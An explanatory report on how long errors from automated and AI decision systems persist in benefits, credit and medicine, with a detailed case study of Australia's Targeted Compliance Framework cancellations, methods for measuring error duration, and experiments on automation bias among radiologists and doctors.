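# How Long Errors from AI and Automated Systems Last in Policing, Benefits, Credit and Medicine

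## What an embedded AI error is and how it travels

Police forces, benefit agencies, lenders and hospitals use computer systems to help decide whether a face in a video matches a photo on file, whether a claim looks fraudulent, whether to approve a loan, and what goes into a patient's notes. Some apply a formula set by statute, and others write prose. All of them sometimes make errors. Many of these errors do no harm because somebody notices them before they have any effect. Others aren't caught in time, and a few last for years.

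An output passes through a *decision chain*, the sequence of people, records and systems that handle it before and after it affects someone. The Dutch legal scholar van Eck (2019), in *Automated Administrative Chain Decisions & Legal Protection*, studied chains in which one government agency's computer bases its decisions on data that another agency has already processed. Van Eck divided the process into five elements: collecting information, programming the decision rules, making the decision, receiving feedback (an objection, a complaint or a court case) and passing the decision on to other agencies. Computers alone handled 77% of child benefit applications and 90% of income tax assessments. Child benefit is also the first condition for another payment that a different agency administers, so a wrong refusal at one agency can lead to a refusal at the next without anyone making a new mistake.

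An *embedded error* is a wrong output that a later step has treated as fact. The output hasn't changed, but the next person to handle it has less reason to check it.

### One error in six steps

In a hypothetical case, Dana receives housing benefit, works at a warehouse in February and March, and reports both months' wages. The employer files its payroll data late and enters the two months' pay as one sum dated March.

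1. Output. The benefit agency's screening program compares the wages Dana declared for March with the payroll entry for March, finds the payroll figure twice as large, and marks the claim as suspected fraud.
2. Acceptance. A caseworker with forty flagged claims to clear that day opens the file, sees that the two numbers differ and confirms the flag. The error is now embedded.
3. Action. The agency stops Dana's payments and demands repayment with a penalty.
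4. Copying. Overnight the agency's computers send the fraud finding to a debt-collection unit, to another agency that pays for Dana's childcare, and to a register that other offices consult.
5. Detection. In July an officer lays Dana's payslips next to the payroll entry and sees two months of wages under one date.
6. Reversal. The agency revokes the finding and cancels the debt. The childcare agency and the register hold the old entry until someone corrects those too.

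Real errors do not always follow this order. Copying comes before action when a system shares a flag as soon as it creates one. Effortmark's *How to think about errors in services* describes "delayed impact" errors, which cause no trouble when the data is created and become a problem only when somebody uses it later. Some errors may never be detected. Detection here means the point at which someone in the institution who could act knows of the error. Dana knew at step 3 that the finding was wrong, but this does not count as detection because Dana could not revoke it.

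Institutions most easily leave errors half corrected when they have to reverse a decision. Under Dutch law, a decision that a court quashes counts as never having existed. Van Eck found that the agency that made the decision could apply this rule without much difficulty, but the next agency in the chain struggled to apply it in its computer systems. Agencies could also become reluctant to revisit their own past decisions for fear of unforeseen consequences in their IT systems. Van Eck (2019) explains in *No Taxation Without Automation* that once the Dutch tax administration has automatically settled the tax on someone's wages, the income figure acquires an official status, and legislation prescribes when other agencies must use it. This is qualitative fieldwork on two Dutch processes, so it is good evidence of how errors persist but cannot show how often they do.

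### What counts as a wrong output

An output is wrong when it does not fit the facts or the law, whether or not the program ran as its designers intended. For example, code can correctly apply a rule that misstates the statute.

If Dana had earned slightly more than the income limit and lost the benefit for that reason, the decision might be harsh, but there would be no error to correct, and the remedy would be to change the law. Suppose instead that Dana had concealed wages, and the statute required an official to weigh her circumstances before imposing a penalty, but nobody did. A court might strike down the penalty even though an official who followed the procedure could have imposed the same one. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), official guidance for Australian agencies, uses the phrase "incorrect or invalid decisions," which covers both wrong results and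 legal faults like this one. It tells agencies to identify the legal authority both for a decision and for automating it, and to get legal advice before automating anything that calls for discretion.

This distinction matters when counting errors, because a court that quashes ten thousand decisions because they lacked legal authority has not found that ten thousand people owed nothing. In practice, though, legal faults and wrong outputs often occur together. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) describes American benefit notices as generally confusing, contradictory or vague about the basis of a decision. Such a notice can be a procedural violation, and it also keeps people from discovering that the output was wrong.

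### Individual and systematic errors

An *individual error* is a wrong output about one person from a system that is otherwise working as intended, such as a letter sent to Dana because an employer misdated one payroll entry. A *systematic error* is a fault in a rule, model or data source that produces the same kind of wrong decision for many people. Dana would get the same letter if the program used the filing date for every claimant and thousands of employers filed late, and would not be able to tell which kind of error had caused it.

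Individual and systematic errors end differently. An individual error leaves no pattern for the agency to notice, so somebody usually has to object to get it corrected, normally the affected person, who has the payslips. A systematic error has a common cause, so an official with the authority to change the rule or switch off the program can stop it for everyone on the same day, including people who never complained.

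Gilman argues in *Code and Consequences* (2026) that individual hearings, the traditional protection for benefit recipients in the United States, are inadequate against large-scale faults. A hearing officer who sees a recipient's payslips can cancel that person's debt, but the faulty program keeps running. Gules-Guctas analyzed 71 US federal and state court dockets on disability, unemployment and nutrition benefits in *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?* In these cases, the translation of statutes into code had gone wrong because of flawed data, poor design choices or inherent limits of the system. Gules-Guctas concludes that such errors are not isolated glitches. However, lawyers look for many clients with the same problem, so lawsuits tend to involve systematic errors, and the dockets cannot show what share of all errors is systematic.

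*Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens*, a study of US unemployment insurance data, found that automation improved accuracy in simpler programs but could increase errors in more complex ones.

### Stopping, correcting and repairing

An institution that has found an error has three separate jobs. Stopping the error means preventing new wrong decisions of the same kind. Correcting it means fixing existing wrong decisions and records, including copies. Repair means making up for people's losses through back payment or compensation.

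Any of these can happen without the others. Dana's agency could rewrite its matching rule in July, so that it stops flagging new people falsely, but leave Dana's debt in place because no one reopened the old cases. It could clear Dana but keep the rule. It could fix both the rule and the record without refunding the penalty or covering the interest on the loan Dana took out to pay the rent. It could even pay Dana a settlement but leave the fraud finding in the register.

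For large-scale errors, the Commonwealth Ombudsman lists options ranging from suspending the affected decisions, to reviewing and remaking them one by one, to waiving them in bulk. Suspension can be quick, but it leaves the wrong decision on file. Remaking gives each person a correct answer but is likely to take longest, and if the rules have since changed, the agency may also need a working copy of the old version. A bulk waiver clears debts without establishing what each person owed, and it may leave in place any accusation attached to the debt. Gilman writes that fraud accusations are now permanent data points that can follow people for life and limit their access to housing and jobs, and that legal remedies arrive years after the harm.

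### Four kinds of system

A fixed-rule system applies conditions that people wrote down in advance, such as a payment formula from legislation. Its faults typically enter when someone translates law into code. In PONT Data&Privacy's interview *Marlies van Eck* (2021), van Eck gives the example of a law that counts people as residents of a municipality if they live there "for the most part." A computer can't apply that phrase, so somebody turns it into a number, say 80 percent of the time, and a person who alternates between home and work abroad may be wrongly excluded. The fault then persists until someone changes the rule. *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, from iTnews, says the public inquiry into Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt program, described the system as extremely rigid, with rules that stayed as officials had set them until a human changed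 them.

Data matching compares information about a person from several sources and reports where it differs. Dana's flag came from such a system. The program may join the records of two different people, or it may join the right records when their fields mean different things, as when "income" covers a week in one database and a year in the other. The match can therefore be wrong even when each record is accurate. A mismatch also establishes only that two numbers differ, not whether someone meant to deceive the agency. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban count intent among the things that automated systems are ill-suited to measure.

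A machine-learned system derives patterns from past examples and typically produces a score, such as a probability of fraud or a degree of similarity between two faces. A model can perform as specified and still be wrong about many people. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and a model flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. It flags 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, so about 85% of the flagged claims are honest. The list may still be useful for deciding which files to open first, but it becomes a source of embedded errors when someone later in the process treats every flagged claim as fraudulent.

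Generative systems write new text, such as transcripts, file summaries and draft decisions. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025) describes a tool that Nevada was developing for a backlog of 40,000 unemployment appeals. It would transcribe hearings, summarize the evidence and recommend an outcome for a human reviewer to approve or override. Generative transcription can insert whole sentences that nobody said, an error that more traditional automated systems did not make, and staff who use AI to translate into a language they do not speak cannot catch such errors. In *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, the British public-sector practitioner Hopkins argues that a summary with no false statements can still change the meaning of a whole file, for example by turning a witness's hesitation into confident official language or merging two accounts into one.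 Hopkins argues from experience and gives no figure for how often this happens.

### Why most of the evidence comes from older systems

Most evidence on how long these errors last comes from fixed rules and data matching, mainly because those systems are old. Dutch agencies have automated decisions for almost 50 years, according to Radboud Recharge's *How rigid algorithms will soon trouble the government*, and tax systems from the 1970s still run bulk tasks. To time an error, a researcher needs to know when it started and ended, and long-lasting errors tend to end only after years of complaints, lawsuits or inquiries. A summarizing tool that an agency adopted in 2025 cannot yet have produced a ten-year error. Fixed rules also give investigators something definite to examine.

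Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban deliberately treat simple and sophisticated systems as one group, though they acknowledge that others would keep rule-based systems separate. They argue that failures of both kinds do harm on a larger scale than human failures, have root causes that are harder to find, and are harder to contest and fix. The grouping seems right for the later steps of the chain, so the old cases probably carry over there. A backlog of appeals or an outdated copy in a debt collector's files delays Dana just as much whichever kind of program produced the flag.

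The earlier steps probably do differ. Dana could check a wrong number against a payslip, whereas a wrong summary looks like finished work. Hopkins points out that when staff catch a mistake in a draft, the correction usually leaves no record, so an organization may be unable to tell a reliable tool from one whose mistakes careful employees keep fixing. That would especially slow the detection of a systematic fault.

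Finding everyone affected may also be harder when the error comes from a model rather than a fixed rule. An agency that discovers a faulty rule can run the old and new versions over past cases and list the people whose results change. If a model drops context from some summaries and not others, someone has to compare each summary with its source. The difference is smaller in practice, because a fixed rule helps only the people who can see it. Van Eck found that the Dutch agencies' decision rules were not available in a form that anyone could assess, so citizens and judges could not fully check them.

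Rule-based systems have processed claims in bulk for decades. Generative tools can now also produce in bulk documents that people used to write themselves, such as interview notes, case summaries and draft rulings. Shorey reports a warning from legal experts that systems built to speed up determinations can make reviewers feel they must decide quickly too. The same speed could help agencies correct some errors sooner. If an agency suspects a fault and has kept the original recordings, it could have a model check ten thousand old summaries against them, which it would struggle to find enough staff to do.

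## Measuring how long an error lasts

The measured length of an error depends on which start and end dates are used. The *detection lag* runs from the start of the error until someone in the institution who could act on it knows about it. The *containment lag* runs from that point until the system stops making new wrong decisions. The *correction lag* runs from the same point until someone corrects an affected person's decision or record.

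Suppose Dana's agency stopped the housing benefit in April, the officer spotted the misdated payroll entry in July, and the agency cancelled the debt in September. The detection lag is three months and the correction lag is two. *Persistence* is the time from when the error first affected Dana until the agency has reversed the decision and corrected the copies. Here it is at least five months, and longer if the childcare agency still holds the fraud finding. Containment hardly matters in this example, because the program made one mistake about one person. With a systematic error, the containment lag determines how many more people the system affects after somebody finds the fault, and the correction lag determines how long each of them waits.

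Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a good case to practice on, because official investigators have published dates for most of the steps.

### How the automatic cancellations worked

The framework, in force since July 2018, sets compulsory tasks for job seekers on income support, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Someone who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After the fifth demerit, an official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, assesses whether the person can meet the requirements. Anyone found capable enters the "Penalty Zone," where the next failure costs one week's payment and the second costs two. The third cancels the payment, so the person receives nothing for four weeks and then has to apply again.

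The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sets the policy and runs the software, which follows fixed rules. *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a review the department commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte, cites an internal list of 41 key decisions, 30 of which a computer makes with no human involvement.

Under the original law, an official had to cancel the payment after a third failure unless the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. The official recorded whether there was one, and if there wasn't, the computer cancelled the payment at once. On 8 April 2022 an amendment took effect that changed "must" to "may." Officials now also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate, which it might not be for someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025),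 found that neither the software nor the officials' practice changed. The computer still cancelled payments as soon as an official recorded a failure, and nobody considered whether cancellation was appropriate.

All of these cancellations were therefore unlawful. Some of the job seekers might still have lost their payments if an official had considered their circumstances, and this later became the main difficulty in repaying them.

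### From April 2022 to December 2025

The fault went unnoticed for about 17 months, until outside lawyers advising the department on a separate issue raised it in September 2023.

The department then took almost six weeks to ask formally for legal advice. It received a draft in March 2024, paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024 and got the final advice in September. The containment lag was almost ten months. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk, but thought the March draft gave it enough to act on "without delay." On that view, the last three or four months of the delay are hard to defend.

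The computer made 985 unlawful cancellations over 117 weeks, or between eight and nine a week. If they happened at a steady rate, roughly 350 came after the lawyers' warning, and more than a hundred of those came after the draft advice.

The department did not announce the pause. Its staff briefed the Ombudsman's office on 27 November 2024, and its Secretary wrote to the office on 4 December, five months after the pause. A line in quarterly statistics mentioned the problem in late November, and the Secretary described it publicly in February 2025. After the July pause, another 45 job seekers wrongly received automatic cancellations under a different section of the act.

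Correction took longest. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that the department first contacted affected people on 5 June 2025, 21 months after detection. By 1 December 2025 the government had repaid 604 of the 964 people a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each, or close to four weeks of the basic payment. A person whose payment the computer cancelled in April 2022 and who was repaid in November 2025 waited more than three and a half years. Strictly, repayment is repair rather than correction, and the published dates do not show when or whether anyone corrected the cancellation on each person's file.

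### Why the internal checks missed it

Both agencies had quality checks. None of them was likely to set the software beside the amended statute.

The department reviewed how employment service providers recorded demerits, and it tested software releases against its business rules, the written instructions that programmers work from. Software that follows the rules passes such a test even if the rules no longer match the law. Services Australia had a system for checking whether decisions had a basis in legislation, but its staff assumed that the automatic step was lawful, so the Ombudsman thought the check was unlikely to have caught the problem. The agency also had a team that investigated serious harm to customers, but it looked for signs of poor administration, and automatic cancellations appeared routine.

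The assumption went back to the drafting of the amendment. The department's policy staff meant the change to support existing practice, and they thought its lawyers understood how much of that practice was automated. The lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording implied, and did not design it with automation in mind. In April 2021, a year before the error began, Services Australia raised a question that could have prevented it. The agency asked about the removal of "must" and called a meeting on the subject critically important. The two agencies met four days later. The department wrote afterwards that it expected no change to processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

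Complaints did not reveal the error. A job seeker who had missed an appointment had little reason to suspect that the law now required an extra step. The World Socialist Web Site (2025), citing a paper by the advocacy group Economic Justice Australia, reports that other faults in the same system affected 1,326 people, none of whom had ever complained. This is a second-hand account from an outlet hostile to the scheme, but it fits the official record, in which lawyers and staff found the faults.

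### A fix that caused a new fault

Older programming faults had affected those 1,326 people. The first two kept 1,165 job seekers in the Penalty Zone for too long, exposing them to penalties they should not have faced. The department released fixes in August and September 2023, but the software then failed to move people out of the Penalty Zone when an official removed one of their demerits. This new fault led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people before the department corrected it in April 2024.

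Deloitte found that the software's design made such an accident likely. Programmers had written many policy changes directly into the code instead of adjusting the rules engine meant for them. The business rules were spread across several layers, with little documentation. The department had also failed to keep to its own standards for regression testing, which means re-running old cases to check that a change has not broken something else. Deloitte tried to trace 368 business rules and rated only 83 as fully met, though it called this a qualitative judgment. The disorganized code also slowed correction, because staff had to reverse-engineer the system to work out how it had handled a single person's case.

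The table sets out the lags for these faults, using the dates that the Ombudsman and the department have published.

| Fault | Began | Detected | Stopped | Detection lag | Containment lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too long in Penalty Zone (first cause) | July 2018 | April 2020 | Aug.–Sept. 2023 | 21 months | about 40 months |
| Too long in Penalty Zone (second cause) | Dec. 2020 | June 2021 | Aug.–Sept. 2023 | 6 months | about 26 months |
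| No release after a demerit is removed | Aug.–Sept. 2023 | Feb. 2024 | April 2024 | 5–6 months | 2 months |
| Penalty Zone before the capability assessment | July 2018 | May 2024 | June 2024 | 70 months | 1 month |
| Cancellation without discretion | April 2022 | Sept. 2023 | July 2024 | 17 months | almost 10 months |
| Reconnection deadline counted too early | Dec. 2020 | Sept. 2024 | Sept. 2024 | 45 months | under 1 month |

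How the time in the first row divides between detection and containment is open to dispute. Deloitte describes the original faults as undetected for more than five years, until July 2023. The Commonwealth Ombudsman records that the department's IT staff identified the first fault in April 2020, and that other staff discovered in July 2023 that it was producing wrongful penalties. Casey writes in *Another big little Targeted Compliance Framework crisis* that departmental records listed 55 defects, some of which staff had known about since 2020 and left alone. If the IT staff could have acted in April 2020, detection took 21 months and containment more than three years. If they did not understand the fault's effect on people, detection took five years and containment a month or two. The total is about 61 months either way, so it is safer to compare totals across institutions.

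Knowledge of an error can also fail to spread after someone detects it. Deloitte found that as late as May 2025, senior officials responsible for the program were unaware of deficiencies that their Secretary had already publicly acknowledged.

### Why the Ombudsman called the repair unfair

The department repaid people for the older programming faults fairly quickly. *Govt's employment tech raises legal doubts*, an article from the trade outlet InnovationAus, reports that the department told a Senate hearing in February 2025 that it had paid A$1.2 million to almost 1,300 people. In those cases, officials could work out what the software should have done. For the 964 people whose cancellations lacked a discretionary decision, there was no correct result to calculate, so someone had to imagine, up to three years later, what an official would have decided.

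The department chose to compensate only people who it judged would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion properly. Its reviewers first searched the existing files for evidence that a person had suffered a loss. If they found too little, they invited the person to send more. Anyone who had also borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this neither fair nor reasonable, because people who had done nothing to cause the error had to find old evidence that the delay had made harder to find. The first letter did not tell people when the cancellation had happened or why, and the letter announcing compensation left out the amount. In February 2025, seven months after the department had paused those cancellations, Services Australia was still warning a job seeker that another failure could lead to one. Many recipients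 were in a poor position to put together a case. About 24% had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness or mental illness. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, against 16% of people using the employment service. The Ombudsman would have preferred the agencies to ask people about all their losses at the start and decide once.

Sorting the 964 people was probably not worth the extra months, because four weeks of income support for all of them comes to only around A$1.4 million. The department did have a reason to sort them. The scheme it used compensates for actual loss, and a flat payment to everyone would have included people whom an official would lawfully have cut off.

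### The larger set of cancellations

In September 2024, while staff were changing the software, the department found the fault in the last row of the table. A job seeker whose payment is on hold has four weeks to "reconnect," for example by attending the appointment they missed, before the payment can be cancelled. The computer had counted those four weeks from the notice of the original failure instead of the later notice telling the person to reconnect, so people had about two days less than they should have. The department paused these cancellations within the month, which suggests that it had learned something from the previous ten-month delay. However, the fault had existed since December 2020, according to the department's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks*.

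A Guardian analysis in September 2025, which the Ombudsman cites, put the number of Australians with illegally cancelled payments at more than 300,000. That figure is plausible as a count of cancellations. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) says in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* that the government cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in the year before the pause. At that rate, there would be about 300,000 cancellations over the 45 months the fault lasted. The department also accepts in *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* that the system "generally" applied these cancellations too early.

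The number of people who lost money they would otherwise have kept is surely much smaller than 300,000, because the same person could appear twice, and someone who had found a job and ignored the notices would have lost the payment two days later anyway. The dates alone don't show how many people would have reconnected in those two days.

According to The Point (2026), the government set aside A$44 million in December 2025, mostly for human decision-makers and partly for compensation. The department began inviting claims in October 2026, almost six years after the earliest affected cancellations, and aims to assess each within 90 days. The new process requires less paperwork. A written statement will usually be enough to claim the lost income support, and extra losses of up to A$250 need little proof. But people still have to apply, and those who never learned that their cancellation was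 wrong are probably the least likely to.

According to its updates, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations restarted the reconnection cancellations on 26 October 2026, with corrected dates and clearer notices. It also restarted suspensions for people who refuse work, and expects to restart the other paused penalties in early 2027. In *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026), advocates said the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions. The 2022 act that created the discretion also required the Secretary to issue digital protections for job seekers, but these were overdue and still in draft in late October 2026.

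### Survival curves and missing errors

A single average leaves out most of this history. Medical researchers use a *survival curve* to study how long patients live after a diagnosis, and the same tool works for errors. The horizontal axis shows time since the error began, and the vertical axis shows the share of errors still uncorrected. The curve starts at 100% and steps down with each correction. The time at which it crosses 50% is the median duration, and the area under the whole curve is the mean.

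Some errors are still open when a study ends, which complicates the measurement. Suppose a study follows ten wrong debts. The agency corrects two after 10 weeks, leaving 80% open. Four others began only 20 weeks before the study ends and are still open then. The researcher can follow the remaining four for longer, and the agency corrects one after 40 weeks while three stay open. The three corrected debts lasted 20 weeks on average, but that figure is far too low for the whole group because the other seven have not ended.

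Statisticians call the open cases *censored* because their durations are known only to exceed some number. The usual way to handle them, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts each case for as long as it is observed. Four debts were still under observation at week 40 and three of them lasted longer, so the estimated share of debts that last more than 40 weeks is three-quarters of the previous 80%, or 60%.

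The cases of the 964 Australians give two points on such a curve. Counting from detection, it was near 100% at 21 months, when the department first wrote to people, and 37% after about 27 months, when 360 remained unpaid. It may never reach zero, because the department decided that some of the 360 had lost nothing. Other errors are never corrected because the person dies. SBS News' *Nearly 44,000 Australians are owed Centrelink refunds* describes people who overpaid debts to the benefits agency because of a procedural error, in cases going back to 2007. About 2,700 of them died before the agency identified the problem. Dropping those cases, or counting them as resolved, would make the agency look faster at correcting errors than it was.

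Undiscovered errors are a worse problem than censored cases, which at least appear in the data with a start date. Undiscovered errors are missing from the data entirely, which statisticians call *truncation*. A list of the framework's known errors from August 2023 would have included none of the unlawful cancellations, although several hundred people had probably lost their payments by then. Deloitte calculated that the software processed over 99.9% of its 640,000 monthly cases without identified error, and compared this favorably with human error rates of 5% to 6.5% in manual data processing. But that figure accounts only for identified errors, and Deloitte also found that the department had no proactive check of all case outcomes, so the true error rate could be much higher.

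Truncation makes new systems look better than old ones. The average detection lag in the table is about 27 months. If all six faults had begun on the same day, an investigator looking back 23 months later would have known of only four, with an average lag of about 12 months. The other two took 45 and 70 months to surface. A review in December 2026 of an AI tool adopted in January 2025 would have the same 23-month limit.

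Known cases are also biased in the other direction, overstating how long a typical error lasts, because ombudsmen and journalists pursue errors that are large, old or shocking. A wrong flag that a clerk clears the same afternoon rarely leads to an inquiry. The two biases do not reliably cancel out, so the documented cases are best read as evidence of how long errors can last.

To better measure how long errors last, a researcher would need a record for each affected person showing when the error began to affect them, when the institution detected it and when someone corrected it, with uncorrected cases marked as open. The Australian investigations give most of these dates for each fault but not for each person. HMRC, the British tax authority, could not give even the average time it took to reinstate payments it had stopped.

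### How many people are living with an error

Duration also determines how many people an error affects at any one time. If the numbers are roughly steady,

people living with an error = new errors per week × average weeks each error lasts.

The number of people living with an error at any time equals the number of new errors each week multiplied by the average number of weeks an error lasts. Queueing theorists call this Little's law. If an agency makes 100 new errors a week and each lasts 30 weeks, 3,000 people are living with one at any time. Halving the error rate to 50 a week would reduce that number to 1,500, as would keeping the rate at 100 and correcting each error in 15 weeks.

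If a system makes errors about 100 people a week, halving the error rate and halving the time to correct errors save the same number of person-weeks, but they don't necessarily prevent the same amount of harm. Halving the error rate spares 50 people a week, while with faster correction all 100 still experience an error, but for half as long. Preventing errors is worth more if most of the damage comes early, as when a missed benefit payment causes someone to miss rent. The two are closer to equal if the damage builds up over time, as interest does.

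The formula also shows why a count taken on a single day overstates the share of long errors. Suppose half of the 100 weekly errors last 2 weeks and half last 58. The average is still 30 weeks and the total still 3,000, but 2,900 of those people have errors that last 58 weeks. An auditor who checked the files on a given day would conclude that about 97% of errors last more than a year, although only half of new errors do.

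The steady-state condition fails when corrections stop. If no one reversed the Australian cancellations individually, the number of people with an uncorrected cancellation rose from April 2022 until the pause, then stayed at 964 for the eleven months before the department wrote to anyone.

### Why faster appeals may barely change the average

Suppose that 10% of the people with an error appeal, and the agency corrects their cases in 8 weeks. The other 90% wait for an audit that comes after 104 weeks. The mean duration is

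0.10 × 8 + 0.90 × 104 = 0.8 + 93.6 = 94.4 weeks.

If the agency hires more appeal officers and cuts the appeal time to 4 weeks, the people who appeal benefit, but the mean falls by only 0.4 weeks, to 94.0. If 20% of people appealed at the old speed, the mean would fall by 9.6 weeks. Holding the audit after one year instead of two would alone reduce the mean by 46.8 weeks.

The survival curve for this agency is at 100% until week 8, then drops to 90% and stays there until week 104. If the agency times only its appeals, it will report that it fixes errors in eight weeks, which is true for only one person in ten.

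The example assumes that an appeal helps only the person who files it. When the error is systematic, an appeal officer who recognizes the pattern can alert the people who run the program. If that leads the agency to correct everyone else's case by week 20, the mean falls from 94.4 weeks to 18.8.

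## Why human reviewers let wrong outputs through

Errors are easiest to stop before anyone acts on them, and many institutions employ people to do that. Dana's caseworker had that job but confirmed the false fraud flag without looking at the payslips. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to stop looking further, even when available evidence contradicts it.

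Reviewers make an error of *commission* when they act on a wrong output, as the caseworker did, and an error of *omission* when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose the agency had also recorded Dana's rent as lower than it was and was paying too little benefit. The screening program looks only for overpayments, so it would not flag the mistake, and nothing would prompt a caseworker to check the rent against the tenancy agreement in the same file.

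Both forms are older than current AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers found them in aviation and in monitoring tasks. In radiology, according to earlier work summarized in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong prompts from computer-aided detection software made readers miss cancers they had caught unaided. Omissions probably last longer than commissions, because Dana can contest the letter that follows a confirmed flag but gets no letter about an underpayment that nobody looked at.

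### Experiments with wrong advice

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from a supposed AI system. For each image, the system suggested a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next, and the radiologists gave their own. The system's first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

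| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers got fewer than half of the misleading cases right, even though they had more than 15 years' practice on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher.

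These numbers overstate the harm in one respect. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the gap between the last two columns combines the benefit of good advice with the damage from bad advice. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the figures to clinical practice, because the system was simulated and the ten correct suggestions were meant to build trust in it. The high error rate could bias the result in either direction. For example, radiologists who see 12 mistakes in 40 cases have more chance to grow suspicious than those who see one a month.

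Other studies did include an unaided comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. The sample is tiny, but the false marks clearly harmed the less experienced readers' performance. In a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, described in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice also pushed accuracy below the unaided level.

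Language models pose the same problem, and their fluent text makes their advice more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in mid-2025, in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors were offered the unaltered recommendations, and the other half were offered a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. NEJM Clinician reports that roughly 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the model.

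Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. Their top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. The flawed set included three cases with sound advice and three with flawed advice. If doctors given this set did as well as the control group on the sound cases, their top diagnosis was correct in only about 62% of the flawed ones. The effect was probably larger among doctors who actually read the bad advice.

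Studies do not all measure automation bias the same way. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation from October 2026, scored a trainee's answer as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. A trainee who would have made the same mistake without the AI also counts as biased under that rule. Designs that record people's judgments before they see the advice are safer to rely on.

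### What makes a reviewer accept a wrong output

Workload is a plausible reason. The registration entry for the trial in Pakistan, Veeva's *automation bias in physician llm diagnostic reasoning*, lists time constraints, fatigue and financial incentives that reward speed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested time pressure directly in an experiment. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assisted assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice moved an expert from the right side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side. Time pressure did not change that rate, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

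A short experiment can't reproduce the effect of reviewing forty files a day for a year. A heavy caseload may also let errors through by limiting which checks a reviewer has time for. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. Dana's caseworker could compare two numbers in seconds, but getting an explanation from the employer might have taken a week.

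Reviewers also have less reason to check a system that is usually right. If one output in 200 is wrong and a proper check takes ten minutes, a reviewer works for about 33 hours to find each error. Most of that time looks wasted to the reviewer and to a manager who counts closed files. Trusting the system is reasonable for most outputs, but it can cause serious harm when one is wrong. The language models in these experiments are now old, and reviewers get even less practice at finding mistakes when they work with better ones. That could make them defer more, although the total number of errors might still fall.

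The order in which reviewers see information also affects their judgment. People tend to *anchor* on the first answer they see and adjust too little when they see other evidence. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested human-first and AI-first judgment with 19 veterinary radiologists. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but its advice improved their results only marginally because they relied on it too much when it was wrong. In a benefit office, a caseworker who opens a file headed "suspected fraud" may read a gap between two wage figures as concealment, when without the heading it might have looked like a payroll mistake.

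Finally, several people who share responsibility for a decision may each assume that someone else has checked it. In the unlawful Australian cancellations, the department's policy staff and lawyers each relied on the other. Dratsch suggested in the RSNA release that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. Shared responsibility is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is weaker than for anchoring because none of the experiments above varied who was responsible.

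### Evidence that people do not simply defer

Some experiments found little sign of automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc showed participants in the Netherlands a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when they were told it came from an algorithm.

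That result rules out a special deference to machines, but people may still give too much weight to advice from any source. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an earlier medical experiment by Gaube and colleagues that also suggests this. Humans wrote all the advice, some of which was labeled as coming from AI, and wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had. Replacing a program's recommendation with a colleague's would therefore not solve the problem.

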